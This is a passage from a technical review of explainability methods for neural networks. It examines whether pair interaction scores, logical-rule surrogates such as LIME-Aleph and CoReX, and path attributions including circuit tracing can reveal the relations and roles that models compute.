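Integrated Jacobians do the same job with derivatives. As *Interpretable Text Embeddings and Text Similarity Explanation* (2025) notes, both methods multiply two matrices that connect inputs to embedding dimensions. BiLRP obtains the matrices from LRP's rules, while Integrated Jacobians average slopes between a baseline and the input. Moeller, Tilli and colleagues (2024), in *Explaining Caption-Image Interactions in CLIP models with Second-Order Attributions*, extended the method from pairs of texts to images and captions. For an image a and a caption b, with baselines a′ and b′, they start from

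f(a, b) − f(a′, b) − f(a, b′) + f(a′, b′)

This is the interaction score for two parts, with the whole image as one part and the whole caption as the other. It equals a double integral of the cross derivative, and because the encoders are separate, the integral factors into one part for each. The score for image feature i and caption feature j is

Aᵢⱼ = (a − a′)ᵢ · (Σₖ Jᵃₖᵢ Jᵇₖⱼ) · (b − b′)ⱼ

where Jᵃₖᵢ is the average slope of embedding dimension k with respect to feature i along the path from a′ to a, and Jᵇₖⱼ is the same for the caption. The scores add up to the four-term difference, apart from numerical error. They add up to the similarity itself only if the baselines have almost no similarity to anything. To keep the result manageable, Moeller and colleagues then sum over vector components, leaving one score for each combination of word and patch. Summing over components is also what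 made W₂ and W₃ look alike.

One test of the attribution method was whether the patch it scored highest for an object's name fell inside the object's box. For OpenAI's CLIP on COCO photographs, this happened 79% of the time, compared with 55% for a simpler gradient-based pair method and 35% for a version of LIME that scores pairs. For a similar model trained on a different dataset, the rate rose from 63% to 83% after further training on COCO captions. The attribution method stayed the same, so the improvement came from the model.

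Moeller and colleagues also looked at pictures whose captions named two or more different objects. The score between a name and its own object was positive 97% of the time, while the score between a name and another object was negative 66% of the time. Pair scores can therefore show which region the model matched with which word, while a heatmap for the whole caption shows only that both regions contributed.

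Matching words to parts of an image still doesn't recover a relation. In a picture of a dog biting a man, "dog" matches the dog and "man" matches the man, whether the caption is "the dog bit the man" or "the man bit the dog". Moeller and colleagues tested incorrect captions, but these replaced one object with another and kept the roles the same. In 100 handmade pairs of captions, the change lowered CLIP's similarity score 95% of the time, and lowered the pair score for the changed word equally often. On a larger, automatically generated set, the figures were 89% and 74%. The pair scores are also calculated for a late layer of each encoder, where attention has already mixed information between tokens, so part of the score at "dog" could reflect the verb.

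*Off-the-Shelf Language-Vision Encoders Predict Human Gaze Preferences in Visual World Experiments* applied Integrated Jacobians to sentences with different verbs, using 18 scenes from a 1999 eye-tracking experiment in which people who heard "the boy will eat" looked at a cake before anyone mentioned it. In four CLIP models, the scores favored the cake more after "eat" than after "move". This could mean that the models assign the cake the role of the thing eaten, but the paper cautions that they may simply associate "eat" with cakes, whoever is eating. It suggests testing this by keeping the verb and changing the person, which nobody has yet done with these scores.

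### Weighted Banzhaf interactions

Integrated Jacobians leave out pairs within the caption, such as "dog" and "bit". Baniecki, Muschalik and colleagues (2025), in *Explaining Similarity in Vision–Language Encoders with Weighted Banzhaf Interactions*, include them. Their method, FIxLIP, masks words and patches and fits a stand-in for the model, as LIME does, but with an extra term for each pair:

g(M) = e₀ + Σ eᵢ + Σ eᵢⱼ

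M is the set of visible tokens, and the sums cover the tokens and pairs in M. Each token stays visible with probability p. A higher p keeps the masked inputs closer to ordinary ones, which matters because a mostly gray image may be unlike anything the model saw in training. With p = ½, all masks count equally, whereas Shapley interactions weight them by the number of visible tokens.

For the two shapes, the stand-in now fits all four runs exactly. R and C have a pair term of 1 and no separate terms, while P has separate terms of ½ and no pair term. Baniecki and colleagues also prove that the pair scores convert back into a heatmap if each token receives

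eᵢ + p · Σⱼ eᵢⱼ

With p = ½, this gives every shape in every model a score of ½. The heatmap therefore loses exactly the information in the pair term when it combines joint and separate effects.

Their main test of object recognition used four photographs joined into one picture and a caption naming one to four of the objects. They calculated the share of the total score with the expected sign, which is positive between a name and its own photograph and negative between a name and the other photographs. Random scores would give a share of 0.25.

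| | One object | Two objects | Three objects | Four objects |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grad-ECLIP, a gradient-based heatmap | 0.68 | 0.45 | 0.33 | 0.28 |
| Shapley values | 0.70 | 0.56 | 0.46 | 0.37 |
| Integrated Jacobians | 0.73 | 0.88 | 0.89 | 0.92 |
| Weighted Banzhaf interactions, p = 0.7 | 0.83 | 0.81 | 0.83 | 0.85 |

The heatmaps collapse mostly because of their format. A heatmap gives a region the same score for every word, so if it spreads positive heat evenly over two named objects, only half of that heat falls on the right object for either name. The share drops to a third with three objects and a quarter with four, close to Grad-ECLIP's results. The test confirms that matching several words to several regions requires pair scores, but it doesn't show that the heatmaps gave any region the wrong importance.

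When Baniecki and colleagues instead deleted and restored tokens, their method predicted the effects best and Integrated Jacobians did poorly. They suggest Integrated Jacobians did poorly because they score only pairs of a word and a patch, leaving out single tokens and pairs within the caption or the picture. Pairs within the caption are also likely to contain the information about roles. But masking doesn't change the order of the words, so a model that treats the caption as an unordered set could have the same pair scores as one that uses word order. Their method also scores at most two tokens together, while who bit whom depends on at least three words.

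Including every pair takes a lot of computation. An image with 196 patches and a caption with 30 tokens together form 25,425 pairs. Separate encoders make this feasible because a model can combine a thousand masked images and a thousand masked captions into a million similarity scores. Even so, the method scores only a selection of pairs for larger models.

### Pairs of objects in one picture

Lerman, Venuto and colleagues, in *Explaining Local, Global, And Higher-Order Interactions In Deep Learning*, apply the idea to objects within a single picture. Their example is a driving system that stops for a yield sign only when another car is passing. Neither the sign nor the car explains the decision alone, because each matters only in the presence of the other. Their method, Taylor-CAM, starts from the importance that Grad-CAM gives to image region i and measures how it changes with the features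 of region j:

Sᵢⱼ = Σₘ ∂ importance(i) / ∂xⱼₘ

They square the result, so both increases and decreases count.

In one test, a network had to choose "stop" if a toy picture contained both a car and a yield sign. The sign was drawn as a red triangle. Taylor-CAM usually linked the sign to a car, but sometimes it linked one car to all the other cars. Lerman and colleagues inferred that the network was using a shortcut. Every object had a different color, so if no car was red, the red object had to be the sign. A heatmap would have highlighted the cars, but it would not have shown that the network seemed to be comparing them with each other.

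Taylor-CAM was also tested on a Relation Network, the same type of model as in CLEVR-XAI, using pictures of six colored shapes. The questions asked which shape was closest to a given one, which was furthest from it, and how many others had the same shape. Across 20 pictures for each question, Taylor-CAM's highest-scoring pair matched the relevant objects in 90%, 55% and 60% of cases, respectively. Grad-CAM's two highest-scoring regions did so in 35%, 50% and 40%.

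A small study with ten people is more informative about relations, because the participants had to work out the question from the explanation. They saw the four highest-scoring pairs and guessed which of three questions the network was answering. They were right 76% of the time for "closest", 55% for "furthest" and 48% for "same shape", compared with 44%, 14% and 30% with Grad-CAM. They had more trouble guessing which object the question was about. Their accuracy ranged from 10% to 47% depending on the object's color, while random guessing among six would give 17%.

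Taylor-CAM's scores have a direction, since Sᵢⱼ and Sⱼᵢ can differ. Lerman and colleagues think this could matter, because the meaning of the sign might depend on the car but not the reverse. They add the two scores to simplify the presentation, but keeping them separate wouldn't reliably identify roles. For the bilinear model W₂, the version of the formula that they found to work best gives 3 in one direction and 4 in the other before squaring, even though the model treats A above B and B above A alike. The difference comes from the sizes of the two vectors, not their roles.

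### Ordered pairs in a relation predictor

A network that takes ordered pairs as input avoids some of these problems. *RelateAnything* (Neau, 2026) describes a model that receives an image and a set of boxes and scores phrases such as "riding" or "above" for each ordered pair of boxes. The model combines the geometry of the boxes with features of the first object, the second object, the area around both, and the place where they touch or the gap between them. A transformer then refines this combination using the rest of the scene. The result, which Neau calls pair context, can differ for A with B and B with A. The features of each object also influence the choice of phrase directly, through a separate path.

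The part of the score that reflects meaning is a sum of these contributions, so Neau could calculate exactly how much each one varied across predictions. Pair context accounted for 87% to 93% of the variance, the first object's direct contribution for 0.1%, and the second object's for 0.0%. Removing the direct path lowered accuracy by at most 0.1% of its original value. Removing the boxes' geometry lowered it by 6% to 24%, and using features from a different image lowered it by 44% to 68%.

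Pair context contains the features of both objects, so these figures don't establish that the model relies on relations rather than on the objects' identities. The 0.1% shows only that the model hardly used the direct path. The model could still recognize a man and a horse within the pair context and answer "riding" because men usually ride horses. This is plausible because, in Neau's own results, a table of the model's most common answer for each pair of object categories reproduced about 70% of its predictions.

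The model is also weak at spatial relations, so a large contribution from pair context does not show that it represents relations such as "above" well. The original text encoder gave "above" and "below" nearly identical vectors, with a cosine similarity of 0.95, so Neau retrained it to separate opposites and penalized confusion of the two roles. On a set of difficult spatial examples, the model was right 62.5% of the time, compared with 68.8% for a baseline that used only the boxes' coordinates. Neau concludes that the model's spatial scores are not evidence of visual spatial reasoning.

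### Combining interaction and order

For models R, C and P, the two tests complement each other. The interaction index shows whether the shapes matter jointly, and changing their order shows whether their arrangement matters. All three models output 1 for the original picture. Averaging over both orders lowers the output to ½ for R and P and leaves it at 1 for C.

| Model | Interaction index for A above B | Share of output lost on averaging over both orders | Interaction index for B above A |
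|---|---|---|---|
| R | 1 | ½ | 0 |
| C | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| P | 0 | ½ | 0 |

The first two columns distinguish the three models only when taken together. The last column allows a simpler comparison, because only R's interaction index changes after a role swap.

A model can pass both tests without comparing the shapes' positions. For example, a fourth model could output 1 if both shapes are present and A is in the upper half, wherever B is. It has the same three results as R, because in these pictures A is in the upper half exactly when it is above B. As with P, putting both shapes in the upper half distinguishes this model from R. If B is above A there, R outputs 0 but the fourth model outputs 1.

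## Can an explanation state the relation as a logical rule?

An interaction score and a test of order can together suggest that a model used a relation, but neither identifies which relation. A rule such as "a green square is left of a blue square" states the relation and which object fills each role. Methods that produce such rules for pictures need a list of relations to choose from. Text is a simpler starting point because the first task is only to recognize that a phrase can mean something none of its words means alone.

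### Scores for phrases

Murdoch, Liu and Yu (2018), in *Beyond Word Importance*, explain LSTMs, an older kind of language model that reads a text word by word and updates a running state h. Their method, contextual decomposition, picks a phrase and splits the state into two parts:

h = β + γ

β is what the phrase contributes by itself, and γ is everything that involves other words. The difficulty is that the network multiplies numbers that both parts have influenced. Suppose the phrase contributes 2 and the other words 1 to one factor, and the phrase contributes 3 and the other words 1 to the second factor. The product is (2 + 1)(3 + 1) = 12. Only 2 × 3 = 6 comes from the phrase alone, so β receives 6 and γ receives the other 6. Where the network applies a curved function to a sum, the method averages over the orders in which the terms could arrive, as Shapley values do.

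A phrase's score can now differ from the sum of its words' scores, and the difference measures the negation:

negation = score("not bad") − score("not") − score("bad")

Using the earlier sentiment model's outputs as phrase scores gives 1 − 0 − (−1) = 2. The word "bad", whose Shapley value was zero, keeps its score of −1. In an LSTM that judged movie reviews, the negation scores clearly separated phrases like "isn't a bad film" from phrases like "isn't very interesting". When the same calculation used leave-one-out scores, the results for the two groups overlapped around zero.

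Murdoch and colleagues also collected reviews in which a long phrase had the opposite sentiment to the whole review. They measured how well each method's scores separated positive phrases from negative ones, on a scale from 0 (not at all) to 1 (completely). Contextual decomposition reached 0.74, gradient times input 0.61, leave-one-out 0.58 and Integrated Gradients 0.33. Integrated Gradients gave negative scores to 87% of the positive phrases.

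This comparison favors contextual decomposition because the people who labeled the phrases had read each one in isolation. In *Towards Symbolic XAI*, Schnake, Rezaei Jafari and colleagues (2024) found that, on the same collection of reviews, scores for a phrase without its surroundings matched the labels better than scores that included them. On a second collection, whose annotators had read the full reviews, the result was the reverse. Integrated Gradients may therefore have been correct to score a positive phrase as contributing to a negative verdict, as "favorite" does in "used to be my favorite".

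*Hierarchical interpretations for neural network predictions* (Singh, Murdoch and Yu, 2018) extended the scores to image networks and arranged them in a tree. The procedure scores every word, takes the highest-scoring ones, and extends each by one neighboring word. It ranks the extensions by how much they change the score and repeats this until it reaches the whole sentence. For "not very good", the tree first joins "very" and "good" into a strongly positive phrase and then adds "not", which makes it negative. In a review that the LSTM misclassified, it correctly scored "a great ensemble cast" as positive and "n't lift this heartfelt enterprise out of the ordinary" as negative. The error appeared only where the tree joined the two phrases, so a list of word scores could not have located it.

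The tree can also be built from the top down by splitting the sentence, as in HEDGE, a 2020 method described in *Explainability of Text Processing and Retrieval Methods* (2022). Either way, the tree can only be as accurate as its phrase scores. *Towards Hierarchical Importance Attribution* (2019) sets two conditions for these scores: a phrase's score must not simply be the sum of its words' scores, and it must not depend on the surrounding text. Contextual decomposition meets the first condition but only partly meets the second, because words outside the phrase can still scale its score through the LSTM's output gate, a multiplier that the method leaves undivided.

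These trees can help people judge a model's accuracy. *Interpreting and improving deep-learning models with reality checks* (2021) describes a test in which 11 participants saw explanations of two networks, one with some of its weights scrambled, and had to pick the more accurate network. For photographs, the trees were the only explanations that helped them do better than chance.

The trees record grouping, which is part of composition. They show that "not" applies to "very good" and not just to "very". But each node holds a single number, so the trees for "the dog bit the man" and "the man bit the dog" could have the same shape and the same numbers, with nothing to mark who did the biting. The method also joins only neighboring words or pixels, so it can't pair two objects on opposite sides of a picture without including everything between them.

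### Formulas built from "and" and "not"

Schnake and colleagues score logical formulas, which they call queries, instead of phrases. Their method, Symbolic XAI, first divides the output among all subsets of the input. The term for a subset L is the part of the output that appears only when everything in L is present:

μ(L) = Σ (−1)^(|L| − |S|) · f(S), summed over all subsets S of L

For two words, this is the familiar interaction score. The relevance of a formula is the sum of μ(L) over the subsets L for which the formula is true. The terms in this sum can be weighted, and with suitable weights the relevance of a single-feature formula is that feature's Shapley value.

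Take "not very good" and a model with the outputs in the second column.

| Words present | Output | μ | "not" and "good" | "good" without "not" |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| not | 0 | 0 | false | false |
| very | 0 | 0 | false | false |
| good | 1 | 1 | false | true |
| not very | 0 | 0 | false | false |
| very good | 2 | 1 | false | true |
| not good | −1 | −2 | true | false |
| not very good | −1 | −1 | true | false |

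The formula "not" and "good" is true in the last two rows, so its relevance is −2 − 1 = −3. The formula "good" without "not" is true for "good" and "very good", so its relevance is 1 + 1 = 2. These sum to the output, −1. According to this explanation, "very good" alone would have scored 2, and the negation lowered the score by 3.

A user can ask about a particular formula or let the method search for the one whose pattern of true and false best correlates with the μ values. Schnake and colleagues ran the search on 36 reviews of the form "A but B", such as "Strange it is, but delightfully so", using the language model BERT. The best formula required the absence of words from the first part in 93.5% of cases and the presence of words from the second part in 83.9%. This suggested that BERT's output depends little on what comes before "but". To check, they gave the model only the second part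 of 410 such reviews, and its accuracy was 84.39%, compared with 84.63% for the full sentences. This is stronger evidence than the formulas alone, although similar accuracy doesn't guarantee that the model gave the same answer for each review with and without the first part.

The number of subsets doubles with every added word, so in practice the search includes only subsets of up to four.

Schnake and colleagues say that "and" and "not" are enough to express any logical relationship between features. This is true if the relationship depends only on which features are present. "The dog bit the man" and "the man bit the dog" contain the same words, so every such formula is true of both or false of both. For two shapes, the relevance of "A and B" is their interaction score. That score is the same for model R, which checks whether A is above B, and model C, which checks only that both are present.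 One version of the method starts from ordered chains of features traced through the network, but then adds together all the chains that visit the same features, which discards the order. To state a relation, a formula needs a term with a separate place for each feature, such as above(A, B).

### Networks that compute known formulas

A formula is hard to check against a trained model because we usually don't know what logic the model follows. To address this, Schwenke and Atzmueller (2025), in *Saliency Maps are Ambiguous*, trained small convolutional networks and transformers on logical functions and applied 14 attribution methods to them. Their ANDOR framework combines inputs through AND, OR and XOR gates, where XOR is true if exactly one input is true, and then combines the results through a final gate. Some inputs aren't connected to any gate. The 21 datasets range from a single gate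 with four inputs to combinations of all three gate types. The results below are for networks that answered every test example correctly.

A needed input should score higher than an input that has no effect. When an AND gate is true, every input is needed to explain it, but when it is false, a single false input is enough. Schwenke and Atzmueller counted the examples in which at least one needed input scored below the highest-scoring irrelevant one. The best method, Integrated Gradients, failed on 26% of examples, averaged over the two classes, and the worst failed on 53%.

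XOR gates caused particular trouble, partly because both inputs can get a Shapley value of zero, as an irrelevant input would. Suppose both inputs of a two-input XOR are true and that removing an input makes it false. The output is 0 with both inputs, 1 with either one alone, and 0 with neither. Each input raises the output by 1 if it is added first and lowers it by 1 if it is added second, so both Shapley values are zero. The interaction score is 0 − 1 − 1 + 0 = −2, which shows that the two inputs matter jointly.

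Schwenke and Atzmueller tested what scores for pairs add by building a simple classifier from the scores and measuring how often it reproduced the network's answer. For each class, the first-order version stores the average score of each input value at each position. It then adds up the stored scores for a new example and chooses the class with the better total. The second-order version does the same for pairs of values.

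| Method | Examples with a needed input scored too low | Match with network, single scores | Match with network, pair scores |
|---|---|---|---|
| Integrated Gradients | 26% | 50% | 63% |
| Kernel SHAP | 45% | 51% | 67% |
| Grad-CAM | 46% | 67% | 75% |
| Attention weights | 48% | 60% | 76% |
| SHAP-IQ | 52% | 53% | 61% |

The pair version did better for all 14 methods, with an average match of 66% compared with 58%. But only four of the methods, including attention weights and SHAP-IQ, produce scores for pairs. For the other ten, Schwenke and Atzmueller copied the single scores into a grid. Those ten improved by 8.3 percentage points on average, and the four pair methods improved by 6.6. Most of the benefit therefore seems to come from a classifier that can store combinations of values, rather than from better attributions.

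A further experiment suggests that attribution scores can reveal the answer without explaining it. Schwenke and Atzmueller removed every input that scored no higher than the highest-scoring irrelevant input and trained new networks on the rest. Depending on the method, these networks were 22 to 54 percentage points more accurate than strict deduction from the remaining inputs would allow. Allowing for good guesses reduced the gap to between 4 and 21 points. The new networks had apparently learned to infer the class from the pattern of missing inputs.

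Some of these failures may come from the networks rather than the attribution methods. As Schwenke and Atzmueller acknowledge, a network can give every correct answer while its numerical output still shifts a little with an irrelevant input. An accurate attribution would reflect that shift. ANDOR tests whether scores reveal that inputs matter jointly or exclude each other, but it contains nothing like a role swap, because exchanging two inputs of the same gate never changes the gate's output.

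### Swapping patches to learn a rule

LIME-Aleph, the method of Rabold and colleagues, does perform role swaps. It combines LIME with Aleph, a program for inductive logic programming, which learns general rules from positive and negative examples and a list of facts about each. The method works as follows:

1. LIME scores the patches of the picture, and the method keeps the k patches that count most toward the class.
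2. The method records the color of each patch and lists the relations between them: left of, right of, above, below, directly on and directly under.
3. For each relation on the list, it exchanges the two patches in the picture and updates the facts.
4. It runs the classifier on the new picture. If the score for the class stays above a threshold, the picture becomes a positive example. Otherwise it becomes a negative one.
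5. Aleph takes a positive example, writes the most specific rule that covers it, and looks for a more general rule that still excludes the negative examples. It repeats this until it has dealt with every positive example.

In the first experiment, a small convolutional network learned to recognize pictures in which a green square is left of a blue one, on a red background. Its accuracy on validation pictures was 93.47%. For one picture, the network gave the class a probability of about 90%. Rabold and colleagues kept three patches, the two squares and a piece of background, and set the threshold at 80%. This produced three positive and four negative examples. Aleph learned a single rule that fitted all seven: the picture contains a green square to the left of a blue square.

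The seven examples provide less evidence than seven different pictures would. The method makes a swap for every relation, but "green is left of blue" and "blue is right of green" lead to the same swap. Three patches form only three pairs, so the rule rests on the original picture and at most three others.

The second experiment used towers of three squares, with blue at the bottom and green and cyan above it in either order. The network was right 98.70% of the time. With three patches, Aleph received five positive and six negative examples and learned that the cyan square must be on top of another square. This rule fits nine of the eleven examples, but it would also accept a tower with blue at the top. With a fourth patch, Aleph learned that cyan must be above blue, which places no condition on green. Rabold and colleagues describe both rules as too general. The swaps correctly showed which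 exchanges the network tolerated, but Aleph's rules captured only part of that information.

Of the three models of the two shapes, LIME-Aleph would separate C from R, but not R from P, which checks each shape's half of the picture separately. The role swap has the same limit. Aleph would explain both R and P with "A is above B". The vocabulary that Rabold and colleagues supplied has no term for "in the upper half". Adding one would not separate R from P, since "A is in the upper half and B is in the lower half" would then fit the same examples equally well.

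The training data make such a shortcut unlikely for the green and blue squares. The picture generator placed the first square at random, so both squares often ended up in the same half, and a network that checked only halves would have made many mistakes. But this argument relies on the training data and the network's accuracy rather than on the rule.

Swaps are unproblematic in this world of blocks because exchanging two cells of a grid gives another picture of the same kind. They are harder in photographs. If we exchanged an eye and a mouth, each would bring along some of the surrounding skin and leave visible edges. The classifier might react to the edges rather than the new arrangement, and the method would record a negative example in either case. Rabold and colleagues acknowledge that the irregular parts of real objects are difficult to exchange and suggest cutting them out in a standard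 shape, which would make the swaps possible but would not remove the edges. Exchanging two nearly identical parts, such as two windows of a house, could show how much the edges matter, since the arrangement would stay the same.

### Teapots, vases and faces

CoReX, the method of Finzel and colleagues, avoids cutting up photographs by taking its parts from inside the network. A convolutional network contains filters, detectors that it slides across the picture. A variant of LRP calculates how relevant each filter in the last convolutional layer is to the classification, and where in the picture that relevance lies. CoReX treats each filter as a concept, discards those with low relevance, and draws an outline around the region where each remaining one is relevant. It then works out the relations between the outlines and passes them to Aleph, with the network's own classifications as labels.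 A person can name the filters afterward by looking at pictures in which they were most relevant. For teapots and vases, one resulting rule reads:

teapot(A) if right_of(A, spout, handle)

In the full version, both parts must also count toward "teapot". Because the network's answers serve as the labels, the rules form a surrogate, a simpler model that imitates the network. Finzel and colleagues measure its fidelity, the share of pictures on which the rules and the network agree. The two disagreed on one of 331 photographs of teapots and vases, a fidelity of 99.7%. Fidelity was between 98.6% and 100% on the other tasks, telling normal faces from scrambled ones, women from men, and cancerous tissue from healthy tissue.

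These figures appear to come from the same pictures that Aleph used to learn the rules. If so, high agreement is easy to achieve, because when a positive example fits no general rule, Aleph can store it as a special case.

The faces are the best test of whether the rules capture a relation. The scrambled faces contain the same eyes, noses and mouths as the normal ones, but in the wrong places, so one short rule about their arrangement should be enough to tell them apart. Instead, the broadest rule covered only 44 of the 257 training pictures that the network classified as normal. Aleph had matched the network with many narrow rules, such as "concept 357 is above concept 407". The network may really use many filters for the same facial feature, but these rules are far from a readable statement of what makes a face normal.

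Finzel and colleagues also asked four raters with experience in ornithology or birding to judge explanations of a classifier that distinguished similar species. For 64 items, the raters ranked the usefulness of heatmaps, verbal rules, the two combined, and official species descriptions. They preferred the combination and the official descriptions to heatmaps or rules alone. On a scale where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is chance, their agreement was 0.70 for sparrows but only 0.18 for blackbirds. The study supports the idea that people find rules and heatmaps more useful together, but it didn't test whether the rules are true of the classifier. The official descriptions contain no information about the classifier, so their high ranking suggests that the raters were judging how well each option described the birds.

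### When several rules fit the same network

If a rule describes how the network works, disabling the parts it includes should change the network's answers. Finzel and colleagues first disabled the filters that CoReX had discarded as irrelevant, and then also those that appeared in the rules. On the training faces, disabling the 44 filters in the rules lowered the F1 score, which is 1 for a perfect classifier, from 0.99 to 0.30. On teapots and vases, the score stayed at 1.00, so the network must have had other ways to recognize teapots.

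Even the large drop for faces is evidence only about the concepts, not the relation between them. Switching off a filter removes the eye or the mouth from the later calculation, which would also harm a network that ignored their positions. Testing the relation would require keeping both concepts active and changing their positions.

The rule also depends on the program that learns it. Finzel and colleagues repeated the analysis with another program, Popper, in two settings that differed in how it searched for rules. For teapots against vases, the rules mentioned 3 filters in one setting and 370 in the other, yet both sets agreed with the network on every picture. In another case, they prevented Aleph from using a filter that responded to the border of a picture, and it found different rules that covered all the same examples except one outlier. They present this as a way for users to improve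 an explanation. It also means that many explanations can agree with the network's answers, and that a user's preferences can decide between them.

The direction of a relation can be just as uncertain. The rules for "male" included both "concept 259 is above concept 417", which covered 144 pictures, and "concept 259 is below concept 417", which covered 25. Finzel and colleagues summarize these rules together as meaning little more than that both concepts are present. Aleph could have used a simpler rule about presence, as it did for some of the tissue pictures, but fitting rules to the examples doesn't favor those that match how the network worked.

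LIME-Aleph's rules have better support in this respect because the method changes the arrangement and observes the result, while CoReX only looks for arrangements that coincide with the network's classifications. A similar test for left and right would be easy to add. Mirroring a photograph of a teapot can move the spout from the right of the handle to the left without removing anything. If the network still classifies the image as a teapot, it did not need the spout to be on the right. The bird classifier's training included mirrored photographs with the same labels, which encourages a network to ignore left and right. A rule that one part of a bird is left of another therefore probably describes the photographs better than it describes the network.

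## Do attributions along paths inside the network recover roles and steps?

Path attribution scores the routes that information takes through a network's layers to the output, such as "from A to B to the answer". It therefore stays closer to the network's calculation than a logical rule, which can match the answers without describing how the network reached them. Unlike a pair score, which is the same for A with B as for B with A, a path has a direction. However, this is the direction in which information moves, and it need not match the direction of the relation. To check whether A is above B, for example, a network could send A's height to B's position and compare the two there, or it could do the reverse.

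### Walks through a graph

Before Symbolic XAI, Schnake, Eberle and colleagues (2020) developed path scores for graph neural networks in *Higher-Order Explanations of Graph Neural Networks via Relevant Walks*. The input to these networks is a set of nodes and the edges between them, such as atoms and bonds. In every layer, each node computes a new vector from its neighbors' vectors. A walk is a sequence of nodes, one for the input and one for each layer. The walk 1-2-3 follows the content of node 1 to node 2 in the first layer and to node 3 in the second.

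Their method, GNN-LRP, nests one LRP step inside another. It takes the relevance of the walk's last node, keeps only the part that arrived along the walk's last edge, and repeats this for each layer down to the input:

R(walk) = T₀ · T₁ · … · T_(L−1) · r

Here r is the relevance of the last node, L is the number of layers, and each matrix T gives the share of relevance that goes back along one step of the walk.

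A small example shows what this adds to node scores. Three nodes in a row, joined by edges 1–2 and 2–3, start with the values 2, 5 and 1. In each of two layers, every node replaces its value with the sum of its neighbors' values. The values are 5, 3 and 5 after the first layer and 3, 10 and 3 after the second. One network outputs the final value of node 3, and another outputs that of node 1.

| Output taken from | Output | Scores for nodes 1, 2 and 3 | Scores for walks |
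|---|---|---|---|
| Node 3 | 3 | 2, 0 and 1 | 1-2-3: 2, and 3-2-3: 1 |
| Node 1 | 3 | 2, 0 and 1 | 1-2-1: 2, and 3-2-1: 1 |

The node scores are the same for both networks, but the walks differ. Node 2 scores zero because its starting value never reaches the output, even though all the other values pass through it. Schnake and colleagues point out that a node score may reflect only what the node contributed in the first layer. The walks 1-2-3 and 3-2-1 use the same two edges, so a score for a set of edges would also merge them.

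The number of walks grows exponentially with depth. If every node connects to every other, 30 words and 12 layers give 30¹³ walks, or about 16 billion billion. *Efficient Higher-order Subgraph Attribution via Message Passing* (Xiong, Schnake and colleagues, 2022) presents a faster way to compute the total score of all walks within a chosen group of nodes. It adds up the contributions at each layer instead of at the end, so the computation grows only linearly with depth. For a network that predicts whether a molecule causes mutations, these totals identified a nitro group (one nitrogen and two oxygen atoms) together with the neighboring carbon ring, in line with laboratory studies. But each total combines walks in every order, so it doesn't preserve their direction.

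A later paper, *Relevant Walk Search for Explaining Graph Neural Networks* (Xiong, Schnake and colleagues, 2023), introduced a polynomial-time algorithm that keeps the direction by searching for the highest-scoring walks. The search is exact for walks through individual neurons but approximate for walks through whole nodes, because many weak routes through neurons can add up to a strong route through nodes.

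A walk can still miss a role swap. If we turn "the dog bit the man" into a graph by connecting each noun to the verb and ignoring the articles, we get dog–bit–man. "The man bit the dog" has the same graph unless the edges carry labels or directions, so a network with only this input would give both sentences the same output and the same walk scores. If the input did mark the subject and the object, the scores could change, but a reader would still learn who did the biting from the labels in the input and not from the walk.

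### Edges between a transformer's components

In a transformer, we can treat the attention heads and the MLP layers, which process each token separately, as the nodes of a graph. An edge runs from component u to a later component v that reads what u added to the residual stream. Edge attribution scores it as

S(u → v) = (z′ᵤ − zᵤ) · gᵥ

where zᵤ is the sender's activation on the original input, z′ᵤ is its activation on a contrasting input, and gᵥ is the gradient of the loss with respect to the receiver's input. The loss is low when the model gives the right answer a high probability. If the sender's activation changes by (−1, 1) and the gradient is (−2, 1), the score is 2 + 1 = 3, which means that the change would raise the loss by about 3. The score approximates activation patching along that one edge, without a separate run for every edge. A refined version averages the gradient over several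 points between the two inputs, much as Integrated Gradients does.

This method is promising for relations because we can choose the contrasting input. We could compare "the dog bit the man" with "the man bit the dog", rather than with a blank or a sentence with a word missing. Both sentences have the same number of words in the same grammatical positions. Any edge whose sender gave the same output for both would score zero. Some early edges would score highly merely because the words at two positions had changed, so we would still need to find the edges that carried information about roles.

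Aljaafari, Carvalho and Freitas (2025), in *Emergence and Localisation of Semantic Role Circuits in LLMs*, used edge attribution to look for the parts of small language models (up to about a billion parameters) that handle semantic roles, such as instrument, location and time. A typical pair of prompts was "The courier delivered the package to the", which the model should continue with a destination such as "office", and "The courier delivered the package with the", which calls for an instrument such as "truck". They kept only pairs for which the model got both continuations right.

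For four roles in the model Pythia-1B, the 20 most important nodes carried 89% to 94% of the attribution. This concentration is less striking because Aljaafari and colleagues had already cut each circuit to its 200 highest-scoring edges, and the circuits contained fewer than 40 active nodes. Comparing models is more informative about paths. Among the top 30 components of Pythia-1B and LLaMA-1B, the overlap was 59% for nodes but only 17% for edges. If edges, rather than nodes, represent a role, the two models represent it in largely different ways.

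Removing the circuit for the beneficiary role never hurt performance enough to meet the paper's criterion for calling a circuit indispensable. The circuit for time met that criterion at step 0, before the model had learned anything, so meeting it is weak evidence that a circuit processes roles.

The sentences in each pair also differ only in the preposition, so the courier and the package keep their roles. A model could succeed by learning that "to the" often precedes places and "with the" often precedes tools, without tracking who delivered what. One of the paper's examples is "The driver sent the wall about the", with "plan" as the right continuation. The sentence makes little sense, but "about" still favors an abstract noun. The study therefore doesn't establish that the circuits bind participants to roles, although edge attribution could be used to compare sentences with the participants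 swapped.

### A two-step answer in an attribution graph

Heads and layers are large units that do many jobs. Attribution graphs, which researchers at Anthropic introduced in 2025, use smaller ones. Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues (2025), in *Circuit Tracing*, trained a replacement for a model's MLP layers out of features, units that are inactive most of the time and often respond to a recognizable concept. The edge from feature s to feature t is

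A(s → t) = aₛ · w(s → t)

where aₛ is the activation of s and w is the strength of the linear connection between them on that prompt. The edges into a feature add up to its total input.

*On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues, 2025) applied the method to Claude 3.5 Haiku, a model from October 2024. The model completed "the capital of the state containing Dallas is" with "Austin". In the graph, features for Dallas activate features for Texas, which combine with features for capitals to favor "Austin". The graph also contains a shortcut that bypasses Texas.

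The graph describes the replacement model, so Lindsey and colleagues tested the path in the original model. Suppressing the Dallas features weakened the Texas features but hardly changed those for saying a capital, and the model named other state capitals. Suppressing the features for saying a capital made the model give answers that weren't capitals. When they replaced the Texas features with California features, taken from the same prompt with Oakland in place of Dallas, the model answered "Sacramento".

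This is good evidence that the graph recovered an intermediate step. A heatmap could not have shown that step, because it highlights words in the prompt and "Texas" isn't one of them. But Lindsey and colleagues estimate that the graphs give satisfying insight for only about a quarter of the prompts they tried, and they chose their examples from the successes. In a more systematic check, Ameisen and colleagues found a correlation of 0.72 between one feature's influence on another in the graph and the effect of switching the first feature off in the model.

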